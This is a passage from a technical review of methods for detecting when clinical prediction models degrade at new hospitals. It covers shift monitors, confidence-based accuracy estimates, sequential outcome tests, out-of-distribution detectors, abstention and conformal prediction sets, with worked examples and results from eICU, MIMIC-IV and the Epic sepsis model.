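| MMD on inputs, with a learned similarity score | 9% | 12% | 27% |

D3M needed 100 patients to reach 93% and 200 to reach 99%. Its results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points at 50 patients. The team counted only runs in which D3M raised false alarms on fewer than 10% of source batches, and repeated the experiment until they had ten such runs. A hospital could make the same check before using the monitor, but it might have to set the monitor up several times before it passed.

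With 50 patients, the best method was the classifier, which detects any difference between the hospitals, harmful or not. Every shift in this experiment was harmful, so no method could score worse for flagging harmless shifts.

#### General medical wards

The team's second test included a benign shift. It used records of more than 200,000 patients from general medical wards at seven hospitals. The team trained a model to predict death within 14 days, using admissions up to mid-2017, and applied it to batches of 200 from each half-year from 2018 to 2021. The model's performance hardly changed, so any alarm would have been false. With α set at 0.05, D3M had a low false-alarm rate, and the competing methods raised more false alarms.

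For a harmful shift, they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on batches with a growing share of patients over 85. All the methods detected the shift, and D3M detected the resulting loss of accuracy about as reliably as the best of the others. This is a weak test because the groups' death rates were so far apart, at 0.8% for the younger patients and 7.8% for the oldest. Hospitals are more likely to face a moderate loss of accuracy alongside harmless changes, which neither experiment tests.

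These patients probably overlap with those of Subasri and colleagues, since both studies used seven hospitals and predicted death within 14 days, and they share two authors. If the patients do overlap, the stable performance through 2020 and 2021 is another reason to doubt that an unchanged model's performance collapsed during the pandemic. But the two models differed, and a few weeks of poor performance might not show up in a half-year average.

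#### What D3M assumes

The guarantees apply to an idealised version of D3M that searches every model with low error at the source, and they assume no concept shift. Under this assumption, the false-alarm rate for a benign shift stays close to α if the training set is large enough. The number of patients needed to detect a harmful shift falls as the shift becomes more severe.

The theory also identifies a case in which D3M fails no matter how many patients the hospital includes. If the hospital's model is poorly trained, other plausible models may disagree with it more at the source than any of them does at the target. The calibration values are then so high that the target batch does not stand out, and D3M detects the harm little more often than it raises false alarms. Training a more accurate model can solve this.

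D3M can respond quickly because it does not need patient outcomes. A unit with 4,400 intensive-care patients a year, about as many as the Boston hospital in MIMIC-IV, would fill a batch of 200 in about 17 days. But the researchers did not test it on intensive-care records.

### Estimating performance from confidence

MOVAL, the tool for images that Li and colleagues developed, estimates how inaccurate a hospital's model has become, which an alarm does not show. It bases the estimate on the model's confidence, meaning the probability the model assigns to its own prediction. If a model is right as often as its confidence implies, its average confidence equals its accuracy. Neural networks are usually overconfident, so MOVAL first adjusts the confidence scores until they match the model's accuracy on source cases with known answers.

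Earlier methods adjusted the model's confidence in the same way for all predictions. This works badly when one outcome is rare, because a model can be overconfident about the common outcome and underconfident about the rare one. MOVAL adjusts confidence separately for each predicted outcome, which also lets it estimate sensitivity and precision. In an invented example, a model predicts death for 200 of 1,000 patients at the target, with an average adjusted confidence of 55%, and survival for the other 800, with an average of 93%. The expected result is that 110 of the predicted deaths are correct and 56 of the predicted survivors die. The estimated sensitivity is 110/166, or 66%, and the accuracy is 85%.

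Li and colleagues tested MOVAL on photographs and medical images. One of the models classified skin lesions and was trained on a single collection of images. On seven collections from other institutions, MOVAL's estimates of the model's accuracy were off by an average of 3.9 percentage points, compared with 20.8 points for estimates based on the model's unadjusted confidence.

MOVAL estimated accuracy better than it estimated other measures. Across the three classification tasks, two of which used everyday photographs, its average error was 3.1 points for accuracy, 8.1 for AUROC (0.081 on a scale of 0 to 1), 15.8 for sensitivity and 24.1 for precision. The systematic review of intensive-care models found that AUROC fell by an average of 0.037 between internal and external tests. If MOVAL's AUROC errors were at least as large on hospital records as on these images, it could not reliably detect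 a loss of that size.

The paper recommends MOVAL mainly for acquisition shifts, in which a different scanner or imaging protocol changes the input but the model's confidence still reflects how often it is right. It advises against relying on MOVAL when the patient population or the definition of the outcome changes. A move from eICU to MIMIC-IV changes both, along with the equipment. MOVAL is less sensitive to changes in how common the outcome is, though it works best when the rates are similar.

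About 60 labelled source images per class were enough for stable estimates. MOVAL needs no outcomes from the target, so an estimate is available as soon as a batch of images is complete. The method does not control how often a hospital would act on a wrong estimate. Li and colleagues therefore recommend a manual review when the estimate falls below an acceptable level, when different confidence scores give conflicting estimates, or when the estimated outcome rate differs substantially from the source rate.

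### Checking outcomes as they arrive

Once outcomes are available, the hospital can count the model's errors, but it is hard to tell whether a rise in errors is more than chance, especially if someone checks every week. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run each week on new patients, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Making each test stricter would reduce false alarms, but the hospital would take longer to notice real problems.

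The sequential test that Podkopaev and Ramdas designed limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the hospital looks. It works like this:

1. The developers use source patients to calculate an upper bound U on the model's error rate there.
2. The hospital chooses a tolerance ε, the rise in error that it is willing to accept.
3. After each new outcome, the software recalculates a lower bound L on the error rate at the target. This bound is wide enough to hold at every look simultaneously.
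4. The monitor raises an alarm when L > U + ε.

If the true rise in error never exceeds the tolerance, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most a chosen value δ. This guarantee holds for any kind of shift, but it requires independent patients and a measure of error with a fixed maximum, such as the share of wrong predictions or the Brier score.

The nursing-home example shows how long detection could take. The model's error rate is 14.5% at the source, and a sample of 1,000 source patients might give an upper bound of 17%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the monitor raises an alarm only when the lower bound on the target error rate exceeds 22%. If only the age mix changes, the true error rate is 19%, which is within the tolerance, so there should be no alarm. If the older patients are also frailer, the true error rate is 25%. Even a bound valid for only a single look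 would need about 560 outcomes to exceed 22%, and a bound valid at every look would need more. Waiting for each outcome to be known adds to the delay.

The delay can be much longer if the model works well at first. To allow for gradual change, one version of the test tracks the average error since monitoring began, so early successes offset later failures. After 1,000 patients at an error rate of 14.5%, it would take another 2,500 at 25% for the average to reach 22%. The hospital can avoid this by starting a new test at every time point and acting on the first alarm from any of them. This changes the guarantee. False alarms will eventually occur, but on average at least 1/δ observations apart. With δ at 5%, that could mean a false alarm every 20 patients on average, so the hospital would have to choose a far smaller value and accept slower detection.

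Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on simulated data and on altered images. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although this looks like the mildest change to a person. For a network that recognises objects, only the heaviest of three levels of artificial fog was consistently harmful. The monitor separated harmful from tolerable changes in these experiments, but the experiments do not show how well it works with the delays and gaps in hospital records.

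#### Adaptive monitoring of text and images

Repeated checks for shift are also possible without outcome data. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) developed a monitor for text and images. They tested it on three datasets, including one from a clinical AI scribe, a program that drafts medical notes.

Before each new record, the software picks a feature that it predicts has become more common and bets part of an imaginary sum of money on it. It wins if the feature is stronger in the new record than its average across a set of earlier records. If nothing has changed, no strategy wins on average, so a large sum is evidence of a shift. If the alarm threshold is 1,000 units, false alarms should be at least about 1,000 records apart on average.

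The software can choose a new feature after every record, so nobody has to guess what will change. In the tests, it detected shifts faster than monitors with a fixed feature at the same false-alarm level. As few as 30 earlier records were enough to control false alarms. Like any two-sample test, the monitor detects change but not whether the change is harmful.

#### Combining a few outcomes with many predictions

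For an outcome such as sepsis, someone may have to review each patient's chart, and a hospital can review only a few. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extended the sequential test to this situation. A second model guesses the outcomes of all the other patients, and the reviewed charts correct for its mistakes. In the simplest version, the estimated error rate of the hospital's model is

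A + (B − C)

where A is the error rate among unreviewed patients according to the guessed outcomes, B is the true error rate among reviewed patients, and C is the error rate among those same reviewed patients according to the guessed outcomes.

Suppose the hospital reviews 100 charts and has guessed outcomes for another 1,500 patients. If A is 20%, B is 25% and C is 18%, the estimate is A + (B − C) = 27%. The correction B − C removes the second model's bias however poor that model is, but a better model makes the estimate more precise. With the reviewed charts alone, the standard error would be 4.3 percentage points. If using the guesses would lead to the wrong conclusion about whether the hospital's model was right for 11 of the 100 reviewed patients, the combined estimate has a standard error of about 3.4 points, roughly the same as from reviewing 160 charts without any guesses.

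The full method multiplies A and C by a weight, which it updates from past data. If the guesses are useless, the weight falls towards zero and the monitor relies on the reviewed cases alone. The limit on false alarms is the same as in the original test.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two versions on images that gradually became noisier and on a language model that began to receive harder questions. At each time step, the monitor got one case with a known answer and 15 without. The table shows when the true average error passed the tolerance and when each monitor raised an alarm.

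| | Images | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| True error passes the tolerance | Step 600 | Step 280 |
| Alarm, known answers plus guesses | Step 760 | Step 500 |
| Alarm, known answers only | Step 800 | Step 530 |

The guesses shortened the delay by 20% for images and 12% for the language model. A better guessing model shortened it more. For the language model, the alarm came at step 450 with the strongest of five guessing models and at step 509 with the weakest. A method that used no known answers raised no alarm in the image experiment.

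If a hospital reviewed one chart a day and its model deteriorated in the same way as the image model, the combined monitor would need more than five months to raise an alarm. These delays also come from a lenient setting that allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. A stricter limit would make them longer.

The main experiments did not use hospital records. In a hospital, the patients chosen for review must be a random sample of all patients in the same period, which is harder to get than it looks. If the hospital used the first outcomes to arrive, it would mostly include patients who died or went home quickly, and the model may be much more accurate for them than for patients with long, complicated stays. The hospital should select patients at random on admission and wait for their outcomes, even if other patients' outcomes are known sooner.

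### What a hospital can conclude from an alarm

The table uses the nursing-home example to compare the monitors on the same patients. It shows what each monitor should do with enough patients, ignoring false alarms. The last column assumes a tolerance of five percentage points.

| Change at the hospital | True error (14.5% at source) | Test on inputs or predictions | Disagreement or confidence | Outcomes |
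|---|---|---|---|---|
| More older patients | 19% | Alarm | Probably an alarm | No alarm |
| Frailer older patients | 17.5% | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Both | 25% | Alarm | Probably an alarm | Alarm |

An alarm from a two-sample test is evidence only that the patients, the records or the predictions have changed. The test gives the same result in the first and last rows, although the error rate is far higher in the last. The alarm is still useful for finding technical faults, such as a change of units, which staff can repair without waiting to learn which patients died.

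Disagreement is a stronger reason for concern because the source data do not determine what to predict for these patients. The hospital could reasonably ask doctors to rely less on the model while it collects outcomes. A low estimate from MOVAL would justify the same precaution, but its size would be meaningful only if nothing but equipment or imaging protocols had changed. None of these methods can detect the extra frailty in the second row, so the absence of an alarm does not show that the model is safe.

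Only an alarm based on outcomes lets a hospital conclude, with a known risk of being wrong, that errors have risen by more than it is willing to accept. That conclusion justifies suspending or retraining the model, unless treatment prompted by the model's alerts has changed the outcomes. It applies only to the measure the hospital tracks. In the lactate example, a monitor that counts wrong predictions would miss the rise in the death rate, but one that tracks the Brier score could detect that the predicted risks had become far too low.

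## Tests of methods that withhold a prediction for one patient

A monitor needs a batch of patients before it can raise an alarm, and by then staff have already seen the predictions. Abstention methods check each patient's record before showing a prediction, and withhold it or pass the case to a clinician if the model appears unreliable for that patient. The check can use how unusual the record is, how confident the model is, or which outcomes remain plausible.

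### Scores for unfamiliar records

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection scores each record by how much it differs from the training data. The software flags a patient whose score exceeds a threshold, such as one that only 5% of source patients exceed.

Density scores estimate how common records like the patient's were in the training data. A widely used tool is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record x into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it from them. It learns patterns in the source patients' data, such as the tendency of creatinine and urea to rise together when the kidneys fail. If a patient has high creatinine and low urea, the rebuilt record x̂ will differ from the original. The score is the squared size of that difference, ‖x − x̂‖².

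Distance scores measure how far a patient lies from the source patients. The Mahalanobis distance does this in units of normal variation. For uncorrelated inputs it is

d² = Σ [(value − source average) / source standard deviation]²

Suppose source patients have an average heart rate of 90 with a standard deviation of 20, and an average temperature of 37 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5. If a patient has a heart rate of 130 and a temperature of 39 °C, the heart rate is two standard deviations from average and the temperature is four, so d² is 2² + 4² = 20. The full version also accounts for correlations, and detectors often apply it to a network's internal summary of the patient instead of the raw values.

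A confidence score is calculated from the model's output alone. If the predicted risk is p, the confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, so a risk of 5% gives a confidence of 95%, and a risk of 50% gives the lowest possible confidence. Low confidence may mean that the record is unusual, or that the patient is of a familiar kind whose outcome is hard to predict.

High confidence doesn't show that a record is normal either. For example, if the log-odds of death in a logistic regression are −3 + 0.5 × lactate, a patient with a lactate of 2 has a predicted risk of 12%, so the confidence is 88%. If a software fault multiplies the lactate by ten, the predicted risk and the confidence both rise to 99.9%.

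Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, found this overconfidence in most of the models they tested. They trained networks to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data in MIMIC-III or eICU, then multiplied one input at a time by factors from 10 to 10,000. Most models became more confident as the factor grew. Combining several ordinary networks did not help, because they all extended similar boundaries into regions without data. An autoencoder and another density model did detect the corrupted values. But when the team left whole patient groups out of training, such as elective admissions or people with epilepsy, newborns were the only group that any method reliably detected afterwards.

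### The eICU and MIMIC-IV benchmark

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, ran a larger comparison of 7 density models and 17 detectors that work on top of a trained mortality model. They trained detectors on each database and tested whether they flagged patients from the other as unfamiliar. They also ran tests within single databases, such as training the detectors on patients over 70 and checking whether they flagged younger ones. Another test used patients first admitted to a heart unit for training and checked whether the detectors flagged everyone else.

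The table gives AUROCs out of 100. Here the AUROC is the chance that a random unfamiliar patient gets a higher OOD score than a random familiar one.

| Detector | Trained on eICU, other database is MIMIC-IV | Trained on MIMIC-IV, other database is eICU | Younger patients, eICU | Younger patients, MIMIC-IV | Other units, MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 96.5 | 99.8 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 79.4 |
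| Mahalanobis distance, in a residual network | 96.9 | 99.7 | 51.6 | 55.4 | 74.0 |
| Confidence of a simple network | 51.2 | 13.4 | 46.3 | 52.4 | 66.0 |
| Confidence of a transformer | 74.3 | 66.1 | 48.1 | 53.4 | 77.6 |

The best detectors separate the two databases almost perfectly but do little better than guessing when the unfamiliar patients differ in age. A simple network trained on MIMIC-IV scored 13.4, which means it was usually more confident about eICU patients than about patients from its own database. The transformer, a network that relates each input to the others, did not do this in the benchmark, but a small artificial example showed that it can also become overconfident on data far from its training data.

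The near-perfect scores may reflect differences in record-keeping more than differences between patients. Azizmalayeri and colleagues prepared the two databases with different programs, and the inputs included the number of measurements in each time window. Unless the programs had already grouped the readings by hour, the count alone could identify the database, because eICU stores vital signs far more often than MIMIC-IV.

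The choice of patients could also have widened the gap. The team removed everyone with a missing value in the chosen variables, although a detector used in a hospital would have to handle many incomplete records. Mortality among the remaining eICU patients was 6.8%, compared with 12.5% in Ulmer and colleagues' study and 11.9% in Uddin and colleagues' study, both of which also required a 48-hour stay. Mortality among the benchmark's MIMIC-IV patients was 12.6%, so the two groups differed more in mortality than the databases normally do.

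The detectors fail in the tests on age, which avoid most of these problems because all the patients come from one database and one program. Older and younger patients overlap on most measurements, so their records look much alike overall. A more informative test would train detectors on some eICU hospitals, treat the others as unfamiliar, and leave out the measurement counts.

#### Newer detectors

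Research on other kinds of tabular data has found that detectors often react to a new source even when the records are of a known kind. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, tested whether detectors could accept known kinds of record from new sources, such as new sellers in an online marketplace, while rejecting kinds absent from training. Eight detectors lost between 5 and 16 AUROC points when the known kinds of record came from new sources rather than familiar ones. In a gesture dataset, one model's median confidence was 0.98 for known gestures from familiar sources, 0.76 for a gesture absent from training, and 0.51 for known gestures from new sources.

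Researchers usually miss this weakness because they split records at random, which puts every source in both the training and the test data. Wu and colleagues instead hold out some sources and score the held-out records using only the remaining sources, which shows how high records from a harmless new source normally score. Their method's AUROC was 7.4 points higher than that of a nearest-neighbour detector tuned to be as insensitive as possible to new sources.

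A developer with eICU data could do the same with whole hospitals, so that the software flags only patients who are more unusual than patients at an unseen hospital normally are. This would work if the new hospital resembles those in eICU, but the software might still flag nearly everyone at a hospital with very different charting software. It is also unclear whether the gain would carry over to mortality models, since the method looks for new categories, and the two outcomes, death and survival, are the same at every hospital.

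Many out-of-distribution detectors depend on the class probabilities of image and text classifiers, which models of survival time or length of stay do not produce. *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* proposes using the trained model to identify which input variables support its predictions. That could keep a detector from flagging a patient because of an unusual value in a variable that the model ignores.

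### Unfamiliar records and wrong predictions

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar records would predict errors poorly if the model works well on many of those records. In Ulmer and colleagues' data, eICU and MIMIC-III were almost completely separate, yet the mortality models transferred well between them. Yu and colleagues' logistic regression from MIMIC-IV also transferred well, predicting deaths in eICU with an AUROC of 0.810, compared with 0.819 for one trained on eICU. A detector like the best in the benchmark could have rejected nearly all these eICU patients, leaving the hospitals without a model that ranked patients' risk of death almost as well as a local one.

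Detectors also sometimes fail to warn about patients for whom a model predicts poorly. When Ulmer and colleagues left emergency admissions out of the training data, their detectors did barely better than guessing at recognising these patients. Mortality models had an AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.74 for this group, compared with about 0.85 for patients in general.

*ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, the Dutch study of patients leaving intensive care, tested directly whether models are less accurate for patients with higher OOD scores. Its models predict readmission or death within seven days, and an autoencoder gave each patient an OOD score. At an Amsterdam hospital, the accuracy of models from two other hospitals stayed fairly level as the score rose, and fell only for patients above the 99th percentile, where the local model also got worse. If 1% of the 15,328 Amsterdam patients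 were above that percentile, the group had about 150 people, of whom only about nine would have died or been readmitted at the average rate. The result supports caution with the most extreme records, but it is too imprecise to set a threshold.

The same study reports a large prediction error that an OOD score is not designed to find. Heart-surgery patients make up about half of all patients at one of the two outside hospitals, but that hospital's model predicted an average risk of 8.5% for heart-surgery patients in Amsterdam, where the true rate was 2.2%. The study points to local discharge protocols and different surgical techniques. The cause is probably concept shift, which a score based on inputs alone can't detect.

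### Withholding the least confident predictions

In selective prediction, a model usually gives a prediction only when its confidence reaches a cut-off. Raising the cut-off lowers the share of patients who get a prediction (the answer rate) and should also lower the error rate among the predictions given. Yu and colleagues measured this trade-off in 1,000 MIMIC-IV patients, using a logistic regression that predicted whether each patient would stay in intensive care for more than 72 hours.

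| | Predictions | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 222 | 22.2% |
| Answered | 765 | 141 | 18.4% |
| Withheld | 235 | 81 | 34.5% |

These figures come from a "trust gate" that the team designed to reward transparency as well as confidence. It combines the confidence C with E, a computer's rating of the explanation attached to the prediction, and S, a measure of agreement with simplified clinical guidelines. A prediction passes if

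0.60C + 0.44E + 0.16S ≥ 0.70

But E and S hardly varied between patients, mainly because the explanations followed a template. At their average values of 0.374 and 0.666, the rule reduces to C ≥ 0.71. Withholding the 235 least confident predictions gave the same decision as the rule for 99.4% of patients. The two methods agreed on every patient in 18 further comparisons, but only because the team gave all patients the same E and S within each model. When the researchers used patient outcomes to choose the weights again, confidence received all the weight.

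Transparency might still be useful if someone could measure it well. Three physicians rated 50 explanations, and their ratings did not correlate with E. But the explanations contained mistakes, such as Fahrenheit temperatures labeled as Celsius, so the test could not show how E would perform on correct ones.

The benefit of withholding predictions depends on how many of the withheld errors reviewers then correct. If they corrected 80%, 157 of the 222 errors would remain, compared with 180 if they reviewed 235 patients at random. The method did not withhold the other 141 errors, or 64%, because the model was confident. One of these concerned a 77-year-old with normal vital signs and kidney function. The model gave a 78% probability of a short stay, but the patient stayed longer than 72 hours.

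#### Answer rates after a move between databases

Yu and colleagues also applied the rule to mortality models that they had moved between databases.

| Mortality model | Answer rate | Errors among answers | Errors among withheld predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV to eICU, logistic regression | 90.6% | 6.1% | 36.2% |
| MIMIC-IV to eICU, boosted trees | 80.4% | 5.4% | 35.7% |
| MIMIC-IV to eICU, neural network | 97.6% | 8.2% | 44.9% |
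| eICU to MIMIC-IV, logistic regression | 80.0% | 4.9% | 28.6% |
| eICU to MIMIC-IV, boosted trees | 70.4% | 4.8% | 34.3% |
| eICU to MIMIC-IV, neural network | 79.3% | 4.9% | 30.3% |

In every row, the withheld predictions were far less accurate than the predictions given, so confidence still helped separate reliable predictions from unreliable ones after the move to eICU. The low error rates among the predictions given are less reassuring because only 9.2% of the eICU patients died, so predicting survival for everyone would be wrong 9.2% of the time. The logistic regression in the first row was only slightly better, with errors for 8.9% of all 5,000 patients.

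About 276 of its answers were wrong. A prediction counted as an answer only if the predicted risk of death was below about 19% or above about 81%. Few patients have a predicted risk above 81%, so most of these errors were probably patients who died after a prediction below 19%. If nearly all were, more than half of the 460 patients in the sample who died had received a confident prediction of survival.

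#### A cut-off with a guarantee

The default cut-off does not guarantee any limit on errors, so Yu and colleagues tested a procedure that does. A hospital chooses a maximum error rate, such as 20%. The software tries 26 cut-offs on patients with known outcomes and selects the lowest one for which a statistical test rules out a higher error rate. The test is strict because trying many cut-offs makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. With 200 predictions and a 20% limit, a cut-off would pass only if no more than about 12% of the predictions were wrong.

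For prolonged stays, the procedure found an acceptable cut-off at a 10% error limit in just 1 of 1,000 random splits of the data. At a 20% limit, it gave predictions for 15% of patients on average, and for none in half the splits. For mortality, it could give predictions for 86% to 97% of patients at a 10% limit, but always predicting survival in eICU would also meet that limit. A guarantee on total errors is therefore of little use for a rare outcome, and a hospital would need a separate limit on missed deaths.

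*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) extends such guarantees to other kinds of error. In an example from MIMIC-IV, the method selects length-of-stay predictions for intensive-care patients that are likely to be close to the true value, and it can prioritize patients with long stays. Both methods assume that new patients come from the same population as those used to set the cut-off.

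### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of plausible outcomes. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* applies it to death in hospital. If f is the predicted risk of death, each possible outcome gets a score equal to one minus its predicted probability:

score(survives) = f

score(dies) = 1 − f

The set contains every outcome whose score is at most a threshold q. It therefore includes survival if f ≤ q and death if f ≥ 1 − q. With q = 0.6, this gives:

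| Predicted risk of death | Score for survival | Score for death | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | {survives} |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | {survives, dies} |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | {dies} |

A set with both outcomes does not indicate which will happen, so it amounts to an abstention. With q = 0.6, every patient with a risk between 0.4 and 0.6 gets a set with both outcomes. If q is below 0.5, the rule can instead return an empty set. With q = 0.3, for example, a patient with a risk of 0.5 gets an empty set. The hospital needs a policy for such cases.

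Developers set the threshold, q, using n calibration patients with known outcomes whom they did not use for training. They calculate the score of each patient's true outcome and sort the scores from lowest to highest. To include the true outcome for 90% of new patients, they set q to the score at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up. With 999 patients, that is the 900th lowest score.

The method works if the new patient and the calibration patients are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. The new patient's score is then equally likely to hold any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than q, in which case the set contains the true outcome. This argument holds even for a bad model. Coverage is the share of patients whose set contains the true outcome.

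At a new hospital, patients are no longer exchangeable with the calibration patients. In the nursing-home example, more of the older patients would die despite a low predicted risk, and those deaths have high scores. If 15% of true outcomes score above q instead of 10%, coverage falls to 85%. Importance weights can correct the threshold under pure covariate shift, but in this example the risk itself has changed, so the hospital would have to recalibrate with outcomes from its own patients. COMPOSER, a sepsis system that hospitals have used in patient care, uses a related conformal check.

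With 90% coverage, more than 10% of the definite answers can also be wrong, because a set with both outcomes always contains the true one. If 300 of 1,000 patients get such a set, all 100 permitted misses can fall among the other 700, so that about 14% of the definite answers are wrong.

#### Separate thresholds for missing measurements

Coverage can be right on average but wrong for particular groups. The missingness paper tries to correct this by calibrating separate thresholds for patients with and without the measurement whose availability varies most between hospitals. In eICU, this measurement was urine output in five of the ten runs and the highest bicarbonate value in the other five.

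The researchers used 106,488 records from 82 eICU hospitals, with different hospitals for training, calibration and testing. The coverage gap in the table is the larger of the two groups' deviations from 90% coverage, in percentage points. The last column gives the average change in this gap when the researchers calculated it separately for each hospital.

| eICU model | Gap, one threshold | Gap, two thresholds | Change within single hospitals |
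|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 4.0 | 2.1 | −0.45 |
| Boosted trees | 2.9 | 2.6 | +0.23 |
| Neural network | 2.9 | 1.7 | −0.04 |

When the team pooled all the test hospitals, two thresholds narrowed the gap for every model. Within single hospitals, the improvement was much smaller, and for boosted trees the gap grew. That increase could be chance, because its 95% interval (−0.02 to +0.47) includes zero. In MIMIC-IV, where the researchers tested one care unit at a time, the gap narrowed by 1.8 to 3.1 points, but all six units belong to the same Boston hospital.

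Pooling can hide errors because errors at different hospitals cancel out. If coverage for patients without a urine measurement is 80% at one hospital and 100% at another of equal size, the pooled coverage is exactly the 90% target, though each hospital misses it by ten points. Cancellation explains most of the shrinkage in error for logistic regression and the neural network. For boosted trees, the error shrinks because pooling gives more weight to hospitals where a group is common. Staff who see only a pooled result would therefore expect more reliable prediction sets than their hospital might get.

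Grouping patients by predicted risk narrowed the gap more than grouping them by missingness in five of the six combinations of model and database, even though the gap was measured on the missingness groups.

#### Coverage of patients who die

In the paper's most worrying result, boosted trees with missingness grouping had an overall coverage of 89.5% in eICU, almost exactly on target, but their prediction sets for patients who died included death only 16.1% of the time.

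Because deaths are rare, a method can reach its overall coverage target and still have low coverage among the patients who die. If a share μ of patients die and overall coverage is at least 90%, coverage among those who die is at least 1 − 0.1/μ. This lower bound is 50% when mortality is 20%. When mortality is 10% or less, the method can miss every death and still reach 90% overall coverage.

| eICU model and calibration | Coverage of deaths | Coverage of survivors | Patients given both outcomes |
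|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, by missingness | 16.1% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| Logistic regression, by missingness | 88.5% | 89.8% | 22.4% |
| Boosted trees, by outcome | 90.3% | 89.6% | 24.6% |
| Boosted trees, by outcome and predicted risk | 90.8% | about 90% | 63.7% |

The first two models rank patients almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.884 and 0.879. Their coverage of deaths differs because the researchers gave deaths extra weight when they trained the logistic regression, which raises its predicted risks. Multiplying the boosted trees' predicted odds by four would leave their ranking unchanged but raise their coverage of deaths from 16.1% to 59.3%. A developer who compared only AUROC and overall coverage would see no reason to prefer one model over the other.

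Calibrating separately by outcome fails for patients in the lowest third of predicted risk, although it seems to solve the problem overall with only a modest drawback. Among the patients in this group who die, none have a prediction set that includes death. Calibrating by both outcome and risk raises that share to 91.6%, but it does so by including death in the sets of a great many patients who look well, and it abstains for nearly two-thirds of all patients.

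### Which patients get no prediction

When the outcome is death, a model that abstains when its confidence is low withholds predictions mostly for sick patients. The gate in the first row of the transfer table withholds predictions for patients with a risk between about 19% and 81%, and even the low end of that range is twice the average risk. The model still gives predictions for patients who are clearly going to survive, but not for those on whom a doctor might most want a second opinion.

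OOD scores can have the same effect, because very sick people have unusual measurements. *STREAM*, a study of physiological states in intensive care, learned the boundaries of five common states from eICU and applied them to MIMIC-IV. Patients who spent at most 10% of their time inside the boundaries had an intensive-care mortality of 33.5%, compared with 3.2% for those inside them at least 90% of the time. A detector that rejected the first group would remove the patients at greatest risk. Its flag might still be a useful warning if staff treated it as a reason to check the patient rather than a sign that there was nothing to report.

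Small groups may also receive fewer predictions. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that uncertainty tends to concentrate in groups with few training records, so abstention can widen differences in accuracy and may even reduce accuracy for a group whose predictions were already the least accurate. In a hypothetical example, a model is wrong for 20 of 100 patients in a small group. It withholds 40 predictions, but only 4 of those are wrong, because most of its wrong predictions for this group have high confidence. Of the 60 predictions it still gives, 16 are wrong, so the error rate rises from 20% to 27%.

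A model that predicts about equally well across patient groups can still have more reliable confidence in some groups than in others. *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.824 for patients aged 18 to 45, 0.811 for those aged 45 to 60, and 0.832 for those over 60. On a version of the AUROC for models that can abstain, the same model scored 0.723, 0.730 and 0.863, so its confidence was a much better guide to errors in the oldest group. The results for men and women were almost the same.

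### What abstention asks of clinicians

When a prediction is withheld, someone has to make the decision without it. The trust gate withheld 11% to 25% of mortality predictions on MIMIC-IV patients when the models had also trained on MIMIC-IV, and up to 63% of predictions about prolonged stays. The extra work may be manageable if a model makes one prediction per patient. A unit that admits 4,400 patients a year and withholds a quarter of predictions would have about three cases a day to review. But a sepsis model that updates hourly makes 480 predictions a day in a 20-bed unit, and withholding a tenth of them would create 48 reviews a day.

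Withholding a prediction can also change how well clinicians judge the case. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment in which clinicians assessed 45 patients for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive lung disease. Wrong predictions can mislead people who trust a model too much, and withholding them reduced this harm overall. But clinicians missed more cases of disease when predictions were withheld, possibly because they read the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

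The experiment tested abstention under unusually favorable conditions, because the researchers already knew which predictions were wrong. The 28 predictions they withheld were correct only 10% of the time on average. In the trust-gate study, about two-thirds of the withheld predictions about prolonged stays were correct. A real system would therefore withhold many correct predictions from clinicians along with the wrong ones, and the experiment does not show whether patients would still benefit.

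## Studies of models in use at hospitals

In most of the experiments so far, doctors and nurses did not use the predictions to treat patients. Studies at working hospitals are closer to practice, but what they can prove depends on whether staff saw the model's output. In a silent run, the software scores current patients but hides the results, so the model can't change their care. In a live evaluation, staff see the alerts, so the records that researchers later use to judge those alerts also reflect how staff responded. A before-and-after study compares patients from before and after a hospital switched a model on. It can detect a benefit to patients, but other changes over the same period can also affect the difference it measures.

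### The Epic sepsis model in Michigan

Epic built its first sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The model is a logistic regression that recalculates a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model, although there was little independent evidence of how well it worked.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model at the University of Michigan's hospital, which had supplied none of the training data. The test covered 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUROC was 0.63, which means that if you pair a patient who developed sepsis with one who didn't, the model ranks them wrongly in 37 of every 100 pairs. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83, which imply 17 to 24 wrongly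 ranked pairs per 100.

| At the hospital's alert threshold | Hospitalisations |
|---|---|
| All | 38,455 |
| With sepsis | 2,552 |
| With an alert | 6,971 |
| With sepsis and an alert | 843 |
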